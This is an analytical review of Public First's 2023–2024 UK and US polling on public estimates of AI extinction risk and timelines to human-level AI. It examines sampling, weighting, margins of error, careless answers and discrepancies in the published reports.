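# Seb Wride and Public First's polling on public belief in AI extinction risk

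## Who ran the polls and how they were done

Some AI researchers fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction by escaping human control or giving someone an exceptionally powerful weapon. In March 2023, Public First, a British polling and research firm, surveyed about 2,000 adults in the UK and about 2,000 in the US. It asked them how likely an advanced AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and when they expected an AI "as smart as a human". It asked about extinction risk again in both countries in 2024. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of adults put the risk at about 10% or higher. Seb Wride, who leads the firm's polling, is a named author on all four reports.

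### The firm, the authors and the money

Public First, which is based in London, describes itself as an independent research consultancy. It sells economic modelling, opinion research and communications advice, and runs regular polls for the news outlet POLITICO. The clients on its website include Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all build AI. Its chief executive, Rachel Wolf, co-wrote the Conservative Party's 2019 manifesto, according to Public First's *Team* page. Stonehaven Global Holdings acquired the firm after the AI polls, in a deal that the sellers' lawyers, Osborne Clarke (2025), announced in March 2025.

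Wride has led the polling team since 2019 and has run quantitative research in more than 30 countries. Public First's profile page, *Seb Wride*, lists him as Director of Polling, though the firm now lists him as a partner. He took the job after an MPhil in psychological research, and has published on how taste in music relates to personality. The 2023 US questionnaire opens with ten items on the respondent's own personality, from "extraverted, enthusiastic" to "conventional, uncreative". These may reflect Wride's influence, though nothing confirms it. He was the named contact when Public First (2022) polled 2,011 UK adults about future technology, nine months before ChatGPT was released.

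Wride co-wrote all four of Public First's AI reports, which share the title *What does the public think about AI?* He wrote up the first UK poll with Jonathan Dupont and Vinous Ali (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), and Jude Wilson joined them for the first US edition (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023). Amy Price and Denise Baron joined Dupont, Ali and Wride for the second US edition in May 2024 and the second UK edition in July 2024 (both Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The PDF version of the second UK edition (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) lists Michela Arena as an author and omits Ali. Dupont, the firm's partner for data and economics, is always listed first. No passage in any of the four reports is credited to Wride alone, so the interpretations in them belong to the group.

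Neither 2023 report names a client or funder. Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, an industry body that requires members to name the client behind a published poll, so the firm probably paid for the 2023 polls itself.

In 2024 Public First worked with the Center for Data Innovation, according to ITIF's *Public Opinion on AI Divided* (2024). The Center is part of ITIF, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Two of the Center's staff wrote the forewords, Daniel Castro for the US and Ayesha Bhatti for the UK. Castro complains that the media regularly vilify AI and the companies that make it, and hopes public support will grow as people see that their worst fears have not come to pass. A partner with those views has no obvious reason to want a high extinction figure, so if the partnership biased the results, it more likely lowered that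 figure.

### The samples and their dates

The 2023 details below come from the reports and their tables. The 2024 details come from *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US* (Murphy, 2024), a short notice on the firm's website.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Adults | Weighted by | Textbook margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023 | 8–14 March 2023 | 2,003 | age and gender, region, social grade | ±2.2 points |
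| US 2023 | 8–19 March 2023 | 2,052 | age and gender, race, education, state | ±2.2 points |
| US 2024 | 1–3 May 2024 | 1,007 | age and gender, census region, ethnicity, education | ±3.1 points |
| UK 2024 | 2–8 May 2024 | 1,010 | age and gender, region, social grade | ±3.1 points |

An earlier notice, Murphy (2023), *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the number of Americans polled as 2,053 instead of 2,052, a minor slip. For 2024, Wride and his co-authors write that they ran four polls across the two countries, but Murphy describes only two. Presumably there were two in each country, with the questions divided between them. The 2024 reports contain no methods notes, however, and Wride and his co-authors do not state which poll included the extinction question or the question on human-level AI. It is therefore safer to assume that each 2024 figure is based on about 1,000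 people, not 2,000.

The Polling Council requires a member that publishes a poll to disclose the dates, the interviewing method, the sample size, the population the sample represents, the weighting and the full wording of the questions, along with tables of the answers. These disclosures let outsiders judge the work, but the Council does not vouch for the method itself. Public First's 2023 US tables are detailed, listing the questions in order and giving weighted and unweighted counts for each age group, ethnic group, region and party.

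The timing of the 2023 polls matters for the extinction question because the people who answered in March had mostly not yet seen eminent scientists on the news warning that AI might kill everyone. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over three months before interviewing began, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March, the last day of the UK poll. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems appeared on 22 March, three days after the US poll closed. The one-sentence statement in which leading AI researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war followed on 30 May. The subject became a normal one for pollsters within weeks of the March polls, and Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about both a pause and extinction on 14 April. By the time of the 2024 polls, the UK had also hosted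 an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Any comparison between the two years therefore spans the letter, the statement and the summit.

### Panels and weighting

Public First lists its method as "Online Survey", and Wride and his co-authors call the respondents "our panel". An online panel is a group of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. The pollster invites some of them and fills quotas until the sample roughly resembles the country's population. This method is quick and cheap, and much commercial polling now uses it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) also drew on an opt-in panel.

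The weakness of an opt-in panel is that people choose to join it. NatCen, a British research institute that recruits its panel by random selection, invited 5,650 members to take its own AI survey, and 3,513 took part, 222 of them by phone. A response rate like this means little for an opt-in poll, because nobody knows how many people never joined the panel. People who are hardly ever online are missing altogether. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government tracker from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, includes some telephone interviews for that reason. The absence of these people could matter more in a poll about AI than in one about, say, bin collections.

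Public First corrects measurable imbalances in its samples using "iterative proportional fitting", which pollsters also call raking. This method adjusts how much each person counts, one trait at a time, and repeats until all the traits match the population at once. For example, a sample of 100 people might be half under 50 and half graduates, with 30 people in both groups, while the population is 40% under 50 and 30% graduates. The pollster first scales the age groups to 40 and 60, which leaves 48 graduates, and then scales graduates down to 30 and everyone else up to 70. This moves the under-50s slightly off target, to 36.5, so the pollster adjusts age again, then education, and after a few rounds the numbers stop changing.

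| Group | People in sample | After matching age | After matching education | Final count | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, graduate | 30 | 24 | 15 | 16.1 | 0.54 |
| Under 50, non-graduate | 20 | 16 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 1.19 |
| 50 or over, graduate | 20 | 24 | 15 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| 50 or over, non-graduate | 30 | 36 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 1.54 |

If 30% of people under 50 and 10% of people aged 50 and over saw a serious risk from AI, the raw result would be 20% and the weighted one 18%. The correction is often about that size. Public First weights by "interlocking" age and gender, meaning it sets a target for each combination, such as women aged 25 to 34, rather than only separate targets for age and gender.

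Some of the adjustments in the 2023 US poll were large. Public First weighted 134 Hispanic adults up to 378, counting each nearly three times, and weighted 1,494 white respondents down to 1,230. Raking corrects only for the traits on the list, which did not include party or interest in technology. The weighted sample had 854 Democrats and 592 Republicans, a wider gap than in the raw interviews (787 to 632) and much wider than the near-even split most American surveys found that year. If people who join panels are keener on computers than others of the same age, region and education, the weighting does not correct for that.

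The methods note in Dupont and colleagues' US report lists "social grade", a British class scale based on occupation, among the weights. The note repeats the UK one word for word, and the version in the tables, with race, education and state, is surely the right one. The tables also include a question in which Americans had to react to more spending on public services "like the NHS", which suggests that the questionnaire was hastily adapted from a British one. This doesn't affect the extinction question, but readers should check the US report against the tables wherever the two differ.

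### What a margin of error covers

The margins in the table of polls come from the standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people. If a pollster repeatedly drew random samples of that size, 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true share. The margin is widest when the share is 50%. For a share near 20%, as in the extinction results, it is about 1.8 points with 2,000 people and 2.5 with 1,000. Smaller groups have larger margins, up to about ten points for the 97 Asian Americans in the 2023 poll.

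Weighting increases the margin of error, since a sample in which some people count three times is less precise than an equally weighted sample of the same size. By the usual approximation, weighting by ethnic group alone makes the 2023 US poll about as precise as a poll of 1,650 equally weighted people, with a margin of 2.4 points. The other weights must widen that margin further. YouGov reports a margin of 3.9 points for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a poll of 1,073 Americans, while the formula that ignores weighting gives 3.0. The margin for Public First's 2024 polls is probably also close to 4 points.

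Changes between years are even less certain, because both polls contribute error. ITIF reports that the share of Americans who feel curious about AI fell from 42% to 39% between the 2023 and 2024 polls, while the share who feel worried rose from 32% to 37%. With samples of 2,052 and 1,007, the margin of error on these changes is about 3.6 points before allowing for weighting, and about 4.7 with an allowance as large as YouGov's. The 3-point fall in curiosity could easily be chance, while the 5-point rise in worry is just above the larger margin.

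The formula covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. It assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not, and it doesn't account for who joins panels, how the pollster phrased the question, what came before it, or people who answer without thinking. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of research on the subject, cautions that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

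### The Panagosha question

The 2023 US poll provides some direct evidence about careless answers. Public First asked how familiar respondents were with artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha". The last word appears to be invented. The firm's tables don't label it as fake, but it has no evident meaning outside the poll, and pollsters do add fake items to lists like this to see who claims to know them.

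Most people passed, with 79% saying they had never heard of Panagosha and 9% saying they didn't know. Another 7% said they had heard of it but couldn't explain it, and 5% claimed they could explain it. About a fifth of those aged 25 to 44 falsely claimed to have heard of it, compared with 3% of those over 55, as did 19% of graduates and 7% of non-graduates.

Public First then asked the 223 people who had claimed to know the word some follow-up questions. Four in five said when they had first encountered it, and 11% said it was more than ten years ago. When asked how they felt about Panagosha, 46% were positive and 6% were negative. Among people who had heard of artificial intelligence, 39% were positive about it and 20% were negative.

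Some of the 223 may have made an honest mistake, since the word sounds like the name of something, while others were presumably clicking through the survey. The firm kept them in, since the Panagosha table covers the same 2,052 people it counts as its full sample. This matters for the extinction question because someone who picks an answer at random has a fair chance of picking a high one. If all 12% had answered that question at random, and half of them had chosen a risk of 10% or more, they would have supplied six percentage points of a result of around 20%. That is close to a worst case, because a person can bluff about a strange word and still answer the next question in earnest. The 5% who claimed they could explain Panagosha are a better guide to how many people answered carelessly throughout. Public First could settle the matter by recalculating the extinction result without the 223,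 but its tables split the answers only by demographics and party.

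## How likely people think extinction or collapse is

### The extinction question and its answers

Near the end of its 2023 US survey, Public First asked people for the overall risk that "an advanced AI causes humanity to go extinct in the next hundred years". They could pick one of six odds or say they didn't know. The first column below comes from Public First's tables, and the second recalculates it without the "don't knows".

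| Answer | All respondents | Those who gave odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| More than 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Don't know | 28% | – |

Opinion varied widely. The most common odds chosen were the lowest offered, but one American in seven put the chance of extinction at 1 in 2 or more. Among people who gave odds, the median answer was 1 in 100 and the average was about 14%, counting "more than 1 in 2" as 75%. Nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from the people who chose 1 in 2 or more.

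The poll's answer options were single points with wide gaps between them. Someone who thought the risk was 4% had to choose between 1% and 10%, so some of the people who chose 10% probably thought the risk was lower. Zero was not an option, so people who think AI extinction is impossible presumably picked 1 in 10,000.

Wride and his co-authors count a risk of 10% or more as significant. That cut-off is reasonable, but the share of people who see a significant risk depends heavily on it. In the tables, 37% of Americans put the risk at 1% or more, 26% at 10% or more and 14% at 50% or more. Many people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so a 1% estimate of the chance of human extinction is hardly dismissive.

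### Two bases and a missing band

Dupont and colleagues' summary says that 21% of everyone polled in the UK put the risk at 10% or more. Their main text gives 27%, which is the share among those who expressed an opinion. Together, the figures imply that about 22% of British adults said they didn't know (21 divided by 27 is 78%), though because both are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 25%.

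The US report has the same pair of figures, 19% and 26%, which imply that about 27% didn't know, close to the 28% in the tables. The summary describes the 19% as "just over a quarter", which is wrong. Dupont and colleagues use the same words for the 26% in the main text, so they probably copied the phrase and changed only the number.

A bigger problem with the 19% is that the three bands from 1 in 10 upwards hold 12%, 7% and 7% of all respondents, which adds up to 26%. To get 19%, someone must have left out one of the 7% bands. The tables print "50%" beside both "1 in 2" and "over 1 in 2", so it would have been easy to overlook one of them.

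The 26% in the main text has the same gap. The report gives it as the share of people with an opinion, and 19 divided by 72 is 26%, but including all three bands raises that share to 36%. The correct figure for all American adults is 26%. The report probably didn't just mislabel that figure, though, because the sentence before it puts "around half" of people with an opinion below 1 in 100, which is true only if the "don't knows" are excluded.

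The UK text gives only totals, so the 21% could also be missing a band. Until someone checks that figure against the British tables, the gap between 21% in the UK and 26% in the US is weak evidence that Americans were more worried.

Whether the base includes the "don't knows" matters because there are so many of them. Excluding them means assuming they would have answered like everyone else if pressed. They may have no view, in which case 26% is the better estimate of how many Americans hold this belief. On the neighbouring questions about AI policy, between 10% and 17% said they didn't know. People who had an opinion on taxing AI often had none on the odds of extinction.

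### Differences between groups

Age made much more difference than gender or party in the US.

| Group | 10% or more, all | 10% or more, those who gave odds | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 30% | 39% | 23% |
| 25–34 | 38% | 45% | 16% |
| 35–44 | 34% | 42% | 19% |
| 45–54 | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| 55–64 | 22% | 35% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Men | 28% | 36% | 22% |
| Women | 26% | 39% | 34% |
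| Republicans | 25% | 36% | 31% |
| Independents | 25% | 34% | 27% |
| Democrats | 27% | 36% | 26% |

The gap between people aged 25 to 34 and those aged 65 and over is 21 points, far more than chance would produce in groups of this size. Part of the gap arises because older people more often said they didn't know, but among those who gave odds it is still 20 points. Women were also more likely than men to say they didn't know, but their answers otherwise barely differed from men's. There was no party divide on this question in March 2023, and graduates and non-graduates were also level, at 26% each.

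Careless answers could account for some of the age gap, because about a fifth of people aged 25 to 44 claimed to know the word "Panagosha". If these bluffers had all answered the extinction question at random, 43% of them would have given a high answer, since three of the seven options count as high. That is not much above the 36% for the whole age group, so removing them would lower the figure only to about 34%. The gap would nearly disappear only if every bluffer had picked a high answer. Some people do tick whatever sounds most exciting, but surely not all the bluffers did, so most of the age difference is probably real.

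### Why some people gave low odds

Public First then asked people who had answered below 1 in 100 to pick their reasons from a list. The American results cover 765 people:

| Reason for answering below 1 in 100 | US |
|---|---|
| Something else is more likely to destroy civilisation | 53% |
| It sounds like science fiction | 39% |
| An advanced AI couldn't defeat human civilisation | 34% |
| An advanced AI wouldn't want to | 28% |
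| It sounds weird | 16% |
| Advanced AI won't exist within a hundred years | 9% |
| Chose the answer by mistake | 4% |

In the UK, 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation, and 12% doubted that anyone would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years. Wride and his co-authors call these answers "not necessarily reassuring". They have a point, because few of the sceptics based their view on advanced AI never being developed.

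The most popular reason, that nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe, also doesn't support a low number, because both could be likely. People who give this reason have ranked the dangers, which is easier than estimating the probability of one of them. The answers about what an AI could do and what it would want are arguments for a low risk, but only about a third of the sceptics or fewer chose each one. "Science fiction" and "weird" are closer to gut reactions, though a gut reaction to a strange claim can still have some value.

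Unfortunately, Public First asked only the sceptics to explain their answers. Asking people who gave odds of 10% or more would have shown whether they feared a rogue AI, a human enemy armed with AI or something out of a film. It would also have let them say if they had chosen the wrong answer. Among sceptics aged 18 to 24, 10% said they had chosen theirs by mistake. If young people who gave high odds made mistakes as often, the figures for that age group would be a little too high.

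### Whether the figure rose in 2024

Dupont and colleagues found that in 2024, 24% of British adults saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within a hundred years. The American figure was 22%, according to their second US report. The published 2023 figures were 21% for Britain and 19% for the US, so both seem to have risen by three points.

Neither the UK rise nor the US rise is convincing alone. The margin of error for a change between two polls is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which comes to 3.2 points for the UK and 3.1 for the US with about 1,000 people in each 2024 poll. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) says the British survey covered over 2,000 adults, which fits two polls of about 1,000 each. If both polls included the extinction question, the UK margin falls to 2.6 points. An allowance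 for weighting as large as YouGov's would raise the UK margin to about 3.4 points if both polls asked the question, or 4.1 if only one did.

Two rises of the same size are stronger evidence than one. Their average has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, or 2.9 with the same allowance for weighting, so an average rise of three points would barely exceed it. That would be modest evidence of growing concern if the 2023 American figure were right.

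It isn't, and the 2024 threshold adds another complication. In 2023 the reports counted people who saw "at least" a 10% chance, while in 2024 they counted those who saw a "greater than 10%" chance. If Public First used the same answer options again, someone who picked "1 in 10" qualifies under the first description but not the second. The 2024 reports don't give the bands, so the American trend depends on which 2023 answers one adds up:

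| 2023 answers counted | US 2023 | US 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 19% | 22% | +3 |
| 1 in 10 and above | 26% | 22% | −4 |
| Only above 1 in 10 | 14% | 22% | +8 |

Each change has a margin of error of about four points, so the first two rows are compatible with no change. The last row would be a real and large increase. "Greater than 10%" is probably loose wording for the same threshold, but this can't be confirmed from the reports, so the American data don't establish even the direction of the change.

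The question also changed. In 2023 it was about "an advanced AI", and in 2024, going by the reports, it was about a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Logically, this should lower the answers, because a superintelligence is only one kind of advanced AI and may never exist. But people may have imagined that it already existed and then judged how dangerous it would be, which would raise the answers. Wride and his co-authors compare the 2024 result with other threats rather than with the 2023 result, and they don't claim that fear of extinction rose.

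Those comparisons are more useful than the trend. In the UK, the share of people who gave superintelligence a greater than 10% chance of causing extinction was ten points higher than the share for an asteroid strike and ten points lower than the share for climate change. That implies about 14% for the asteroid and 34% for climate change. In the US, the share for superintelligence was five points above the asteroid and eight below climate change, which implies 17% and 30%.

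The asteroid question is a useful check because scientists can roughly estimate the answer. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity in the next hundred years is around one in a million or less, yet roughly one adult in six or seven put it above one in ten. They may be guessing, clicking carelessly or using "10%" to mean "it could happen", and some of the people who gave AI a high number were surely doing the same. Subtracting the asteroid share from the AI share doesn't correct for this, since a person can be badly wrong about asteroids and still have a considered fear of AI. But AI's lead over asteroids is better evidence that people single out AI than the headline figure is, and in the US that lead is only five points.

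### Worry, breakdown and takeover

In its 2023 polls, Public First also asked how worried people were about dangers from AI in the next fifty years, and 49% of British adults and 56% of Americans were worried. But when it asked which dangers carried a "real risk" of a breakdown in civilisation over the same period, only 20% of British adults and 28% of Americans selected AI, making it the least selected danger in both countries.

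Some of this drop comes from the format. The worry question required a separate answer for each danger, while the breakdown question let people tick as many as they liked from a list. In a footnote to another question, Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that lists like this produce figures that are too low, since people don't always tick everything they agree with. But the same format applied to every danger, and AI lost more of its support than any of the others in the US:

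| Danger | Worried | Real risk of breakdown | Breakdown as a share of worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 77% | 66% | 86% |
| Major international war | 79% | 56% | 71% |
| Climate change | 66% | 47% | 71% |
| Global pandemic | 71% | 50% | 70% |
| Asteroid strike | 43% | 29% | 67% |
| Terrorism | 78% | 44% | 56% |
| Artificial intelligence | 56% | 28% | 50% |

So format can't be the whole explanation. Many people who worry about AI must be worried about something short of collapse, much as people who worry about terrorism are. Americans were 13 points more likely to worry about AI than about asteroids, yet they selected the two almost equally often as threats to civilisation.

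Public First asked people to choose up to three of the most important AI risks. Among Americans, 44% chose unemployment, 34% chose more dangerous military robots, 31% chose misinformation, and 30% chose an advanced AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation. In the UK, 49% chose unemployment, 39% chose military robots, and 29% each chose takeover and misinformation. Because people could choose only three, someone who thinks takeover is possible but that other risks, such as job losses, matter more may have left it out. The option also covers an AI that tries to take over and fails, so people who chose it don't necessarily think the AI would succeed.

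Surprisingly similar shares of people took breakdown and extinction seriously. In the US, 28% saw a real risk that AI would cause a breakdown within fifty years, and 26% put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 10% or more. In the UK, the figures were 20% and 21%. One would expect fewer people to take extinction seriously because it is far more extreme, although the longer period partly offsets this. People probably didn't distinguish carefully between the two outcomes and were expressing a general sense that AI might end very badly.

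Yet more respondents thought advanced AI would make us safer (32% in both countries) than less safe (18% in the UK and 23% in the US). Since 26% of Americans gave extinction at least a one in ten chance, a few of them must have done so without saying that AI would make us less safe. These answers can be consistent, since AI could prevent more deaths than it risks, but probably not many respondents had thought this through.

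### What people had read before they answered

Public First asked Americans about extinction after many other questions about AI. It had asked how surprised they would be if a drone shot a bystander, a swarm of drones assassinated someone, armies used robot soldiers or a chatbot asked to be freed. It then asked whether an AI could feel pain and whether it should be allowed to vote, followed by questions about the seven dangers, the breakdown of civilisation and the risk of an AI takeover. Just before the extinction question, it asked about policy ideas, including a ban on new AI research.

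All this probably pushed the answers up. People who have just read about assassin drones and an AI destroying civilisation can imagine extinction more easily, and people tend to think that easily imagined events are more likely. But the list of dangers could also have pulled the answers down, by reminding people of nuclear war and making AI seem less dangerous in comparison. The sceptics' most common reason was that something else would destroy civilisation first, and that option gave climate change and nuclear war as examples, both of which were on the list they had seen earlier.

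Public First could have measured the effect of question order by asking a random half of the sample the extinction question near the start, but the tables show only one order. The earlier questions most likely raised people's estimates of the risk on balance, because the survey gave people many more reasons to think of AI as dangerous than as harmless.

An earlier question was also badly flawed. Just before asking about the most important risks, Public First asked about the most important potential *benefits* of advanced AI, but the tables list the risks as the options. Unemployment came top with 29%, and 17% apparently chose an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation. Perhaps someone put the wrong labels on the tables. If respondents really saw this list, about three in five picked at least one harm as a benefit, presumably because they misread the question or assumed it contained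 a typing error. Only 14% chose "none of the above", and a quarter said they didn't know. People who read that quickly may well not have carefully distinguished a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10 chance a few questions later.

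## When people expect human-level and superhuman AI

The odds people give of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years should depend partly on when they expect someone to build an AI powerful enough to do it. In March 2023, Public First asked Americans when an AI "as smart as a human", "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be first developed. Respondents could choose a period, say it had already happened or say it never would.

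| Answer, US 2023 | All respondents | Running total | Running total without "don't knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already happened | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% | 42% | 51% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% | 56% | 67% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% | 63% | 76% |
| 2050–2059 | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| 2060 or later | 4% | 73% | 88% |
| Never | 9% | – | – |
| Don't know | 17% | – | – |

Less than four months after ChatGPT came out, more than a quarter of Americans thought human-level AI already existed. Hardly anyone chose a date after 2060.

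### Two American medians

Dupont and colleagues' US report gives two sets of figures for when Americans expected human-level AI. In the summary, the median is between 2023 and 2029, and 28% thought it had already arrived. In the main text, the median is 2030–2039 and the share is 21%. The tables confirm the 28%. The 21% is the British figure, and the sentences around it match their UK report word for word, so someone evidently forgot to update them.

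The median American forecast for human-level AI depends on how one treats the "don't knows". If they count as expecting it later than everyone else, the median is 2030–2039. Without them, 51% of the remaining answers are 2029 or earlier, which puts the median in 2023–2029, but the margin is so small that rounding in the tables could change this.

Wride and his co-authors put the British median at 2030–2039, but only 49% of all British adults expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. They must therefore have excluded people who answered "don't know", and a median for all adults would fall later. Excluding those answers in the US as well gives a median of 2023–2029, the same as in the summary.

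That median is still a poor guide to what Americans expected of the future, because two-thirds of those who chose 2029 or earlier thought human-level AI already existed. Among the 45% who named a future period, the median was 2030–2039.

### The people who thought it already existed

Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain the 28% who thought human-level AI already existed. Graduates and people aged 25 to 44 most often claimed to know "Panagosha", but graduates were less likely than non-graduates to think human-level AI existed (23% against 30%), and the share was between 26% and 30% in every age group. Women were more likely than men to think it existed (32% against 24%), while men were more likely to expect it before 2040 (34% against 22%).

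Public First got a similar result when it asked which animal came closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI. In the US, 29% chose a human adult, as did 27% in the UK. So a sizeable minority probably did believe AI had caught up with people, at least in the sense they had in mind.

The order of the questions may have led respondents to give earlier dates. Public First asked about timing straight after a series of questions on whether certain events in the next five years would surprise people. In that series, 48% of Americans said they would not be surprised by a household robot that cleaned as well as any human, and 34% said the same of a chatbot that claimed to be conscious and asked to be freed. After several questions like these, 2029 may not have seemed very soon for human-level AI.

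### Little change in 2024

Public First asked the question again in 2024, and Wride and his co-authors found "remarkable consistency". The middle row below is the difference between the two figures they report for each poll.

| Expected human-level AI | UK 2023 | UK 2024 | US 2023 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 21% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Not yet, but by the end of the 2030s | 28% | 27% | 28% | 27% |
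| Total by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | 56% | 55% |

The changes are well within the margin of error of about four points. In the table, the gap between the two countries comes entirely from people who thought human-level AI already existed. Americans were no more likely than the British to expect it to arrive in the years up to 2039.

This stability is odd, because people who see AI developing faster than they expected should usually bring their forecasts forward. Dupont and colleagues report that the share who said AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38% to 54% in the UK and from 42% to 51% in the US. The share who had used ChatGPT more than once also rose, from 19% to 43% in the UK and from 20% to 35% in the US.

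The wide answer options could have hidden some movement, since a person whose forecast for human-level AI moved from 2038 to 2031 would have given the same answer both times. Using ChatGPT could also have pushed people in opposite directions, by impressing some and showing others its mistakes. Many people may not have had a worked-out forecast to revise.

In February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Public First showed British adults a list of 14 possible developments and asked which were likely in their lifetime. 22% ticked AI reaching a human level of intelligence, compared with 23% for nuclear fusion becoming a major source of power and 39% for self-driving cars. When asked which developments were unlikely in the next century, 20% ticked human-level AI, so at least 58% didn't tick it for either question.

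Some of the rise from that 22% to 49% in March 2023 is probably real, but the question formats were too different to say how much, or to credit ChatGPT with the whole difference. The tick-list probably made the 2022 figure too low, and it had no option for saying that human-level AI already existed. Respondents also seem to have given little weight to the words "in your lifetime", since people aged 65 and over were as likely to tick human-level AI as people aged 45 to 54, despite having fewer years left to see it.

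### What "as smart as a human" meant

Public First didn't define "as smart as a human". In the US survey, it asked people what an AI would have to do to qualify only after they had given a date. They could choose several answers:

| An AI as smart as a human would have to… | UK 2023 | US 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feel emotions | 49% | 45% |
| Hold a conversation with a human | 46% | 47% |
| Be creative | 44% | 43% |
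| Discover a new scientific idea | 37% | 40% |
| Nothing: an AI can never be as smart as a human | 13% | 12% |

These standards are very different. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation in March 2023, and it could write a poem, which 23% of Americans required. Someone who required only those abilities could reasonably say that human-level AI had arrived, while someone who required emotions could think it was centuries away, however good AI became at science. In 2024, 50% of respondents in the UK and over 40% in the US still required emotions, only slightly fewer than thought an AI would need emotions to be conscious.

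The 28% of Americans who thought human-level AI already existed probably had one of the lower standards in mind. Only 8% of Americans thought the most advanced AI could feel pain, so most of the 28% can't have believed that AI had the feelings of a human. Public First could check this by comparing the dates given by people with different standards, but its tables don't include that breakdown.

Other answers suggest that few people were thinking of an AI that could match humans at everything. Only 54% of Americans said AI could play chess at a human level, more than 25 years after a computer beat the world champion. That figure also comes from a tick-list, so it is probably too low. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the 28%. In 2024, people rated the chance that an AI could do their job as well as them within twenty years at 4.3 out of 10 in the UK and 4.7 in the US. They were also less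 convinced that AI could do the work of scientists or doctors in that time than that of programmers or customer service agents.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, also left its terms undefined when it asked the US public about future AI, to record how people understood them. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American expected AI to become "general" first, and to reach human-level and superhuman intelligence soon after. Many researchers use "general" and "human-level" almost interchangeably, so even a small change of label can change the date people give.

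### Comparison with expert forecasts

Wride and his co-authors compare the public's answers with a survey of AI experts whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2059. They introduce the comparison by asking when AI will match people "across all types of cognitive task", a phrase that doesn't appear in the question the public answered.

The 2059 figure evidently comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which polled researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. A chatbot that holds a good conversation falls far short of that standard, and an AI could meet it without feeling anything. Many members of the public were forecasting something easier, so their earlier dates don't show that they were more optimistic about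 progress than experts.

Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with nearly identical questions and 2,778 researchers (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The forecast date for human-level AI moved earlier, to 2047, the figure in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. But when AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every human occupation, which sounds like almost the same milestone, the forecast was 2116, 69 years later.

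The reports also compare the public's expectations with prediction markets. Dupont and colleagues note that the British median matched one leading market's forecast in 2023, and in 2024 they describe the public in both countries as "roughly aligned" with markets that pointed to the 2030s. More recent forecasts are similar. As of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

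The British median of 2030–2039 now looks much more accurate than 2059, but its match with the Metaculus forecast is partly accidental. The forecast uses a definition with four conditions, and Metaculus users clearly didn't think any AI had met them by early 2026. By that standard, the fifth of British adults who said in 2023 that human-level AI already existed were wrong, and their answers made the median earlier.

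### AI ten times smarter than a human

In 2024 Public First also asked when people expected an AI to exceed human intelligence by at least ten times. In the summary of their UK report, Dupont and colleagues write that 39% of British adults expected this by the end of the 2040s. In the main text, they write that "around half the public" expected an AI significantly smarter than a human in the 2040s.

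Both figures could be right if 39% is the share of all respondents and "around half" is the share of those with an opinion. That would require about 22% to have said they didn't know, which is plausible given that 17% of Americans didn't know when human-level AI would arrive. But the "around half" sentence appears almost word for word in the US report, which came out first, so it may be left over from there, and 39% is the safer figure for the UK.

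It is hard to tell how respondents interpreted "ten times". Intelligence has no agreed unit, and IQ scores only rank people against one another, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as smart as someone with an IQ of 70. Most people probably took the phrase to mean "much smarter". That would fit the results, since fewer people thought such an AI already existed than thought human-level AI did, and somewhat more thought it would never exist.

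### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

In the UK, 21% of respondents called trying to create a superintelligence a good idea, 51% called it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. In the US, 23% called it a good idea, according to Dupont and colleagues.

In the UK 40% of respondents said they hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to build a superintelligence, as did 44% in the US. The true shares may be higher, since some people claim to know things they don't. People hearing about this for the first time were forming opinions on the spot, and such opinions can change easily. Still, it would take a big shift to reverse the large British majority against building a superintelligence.

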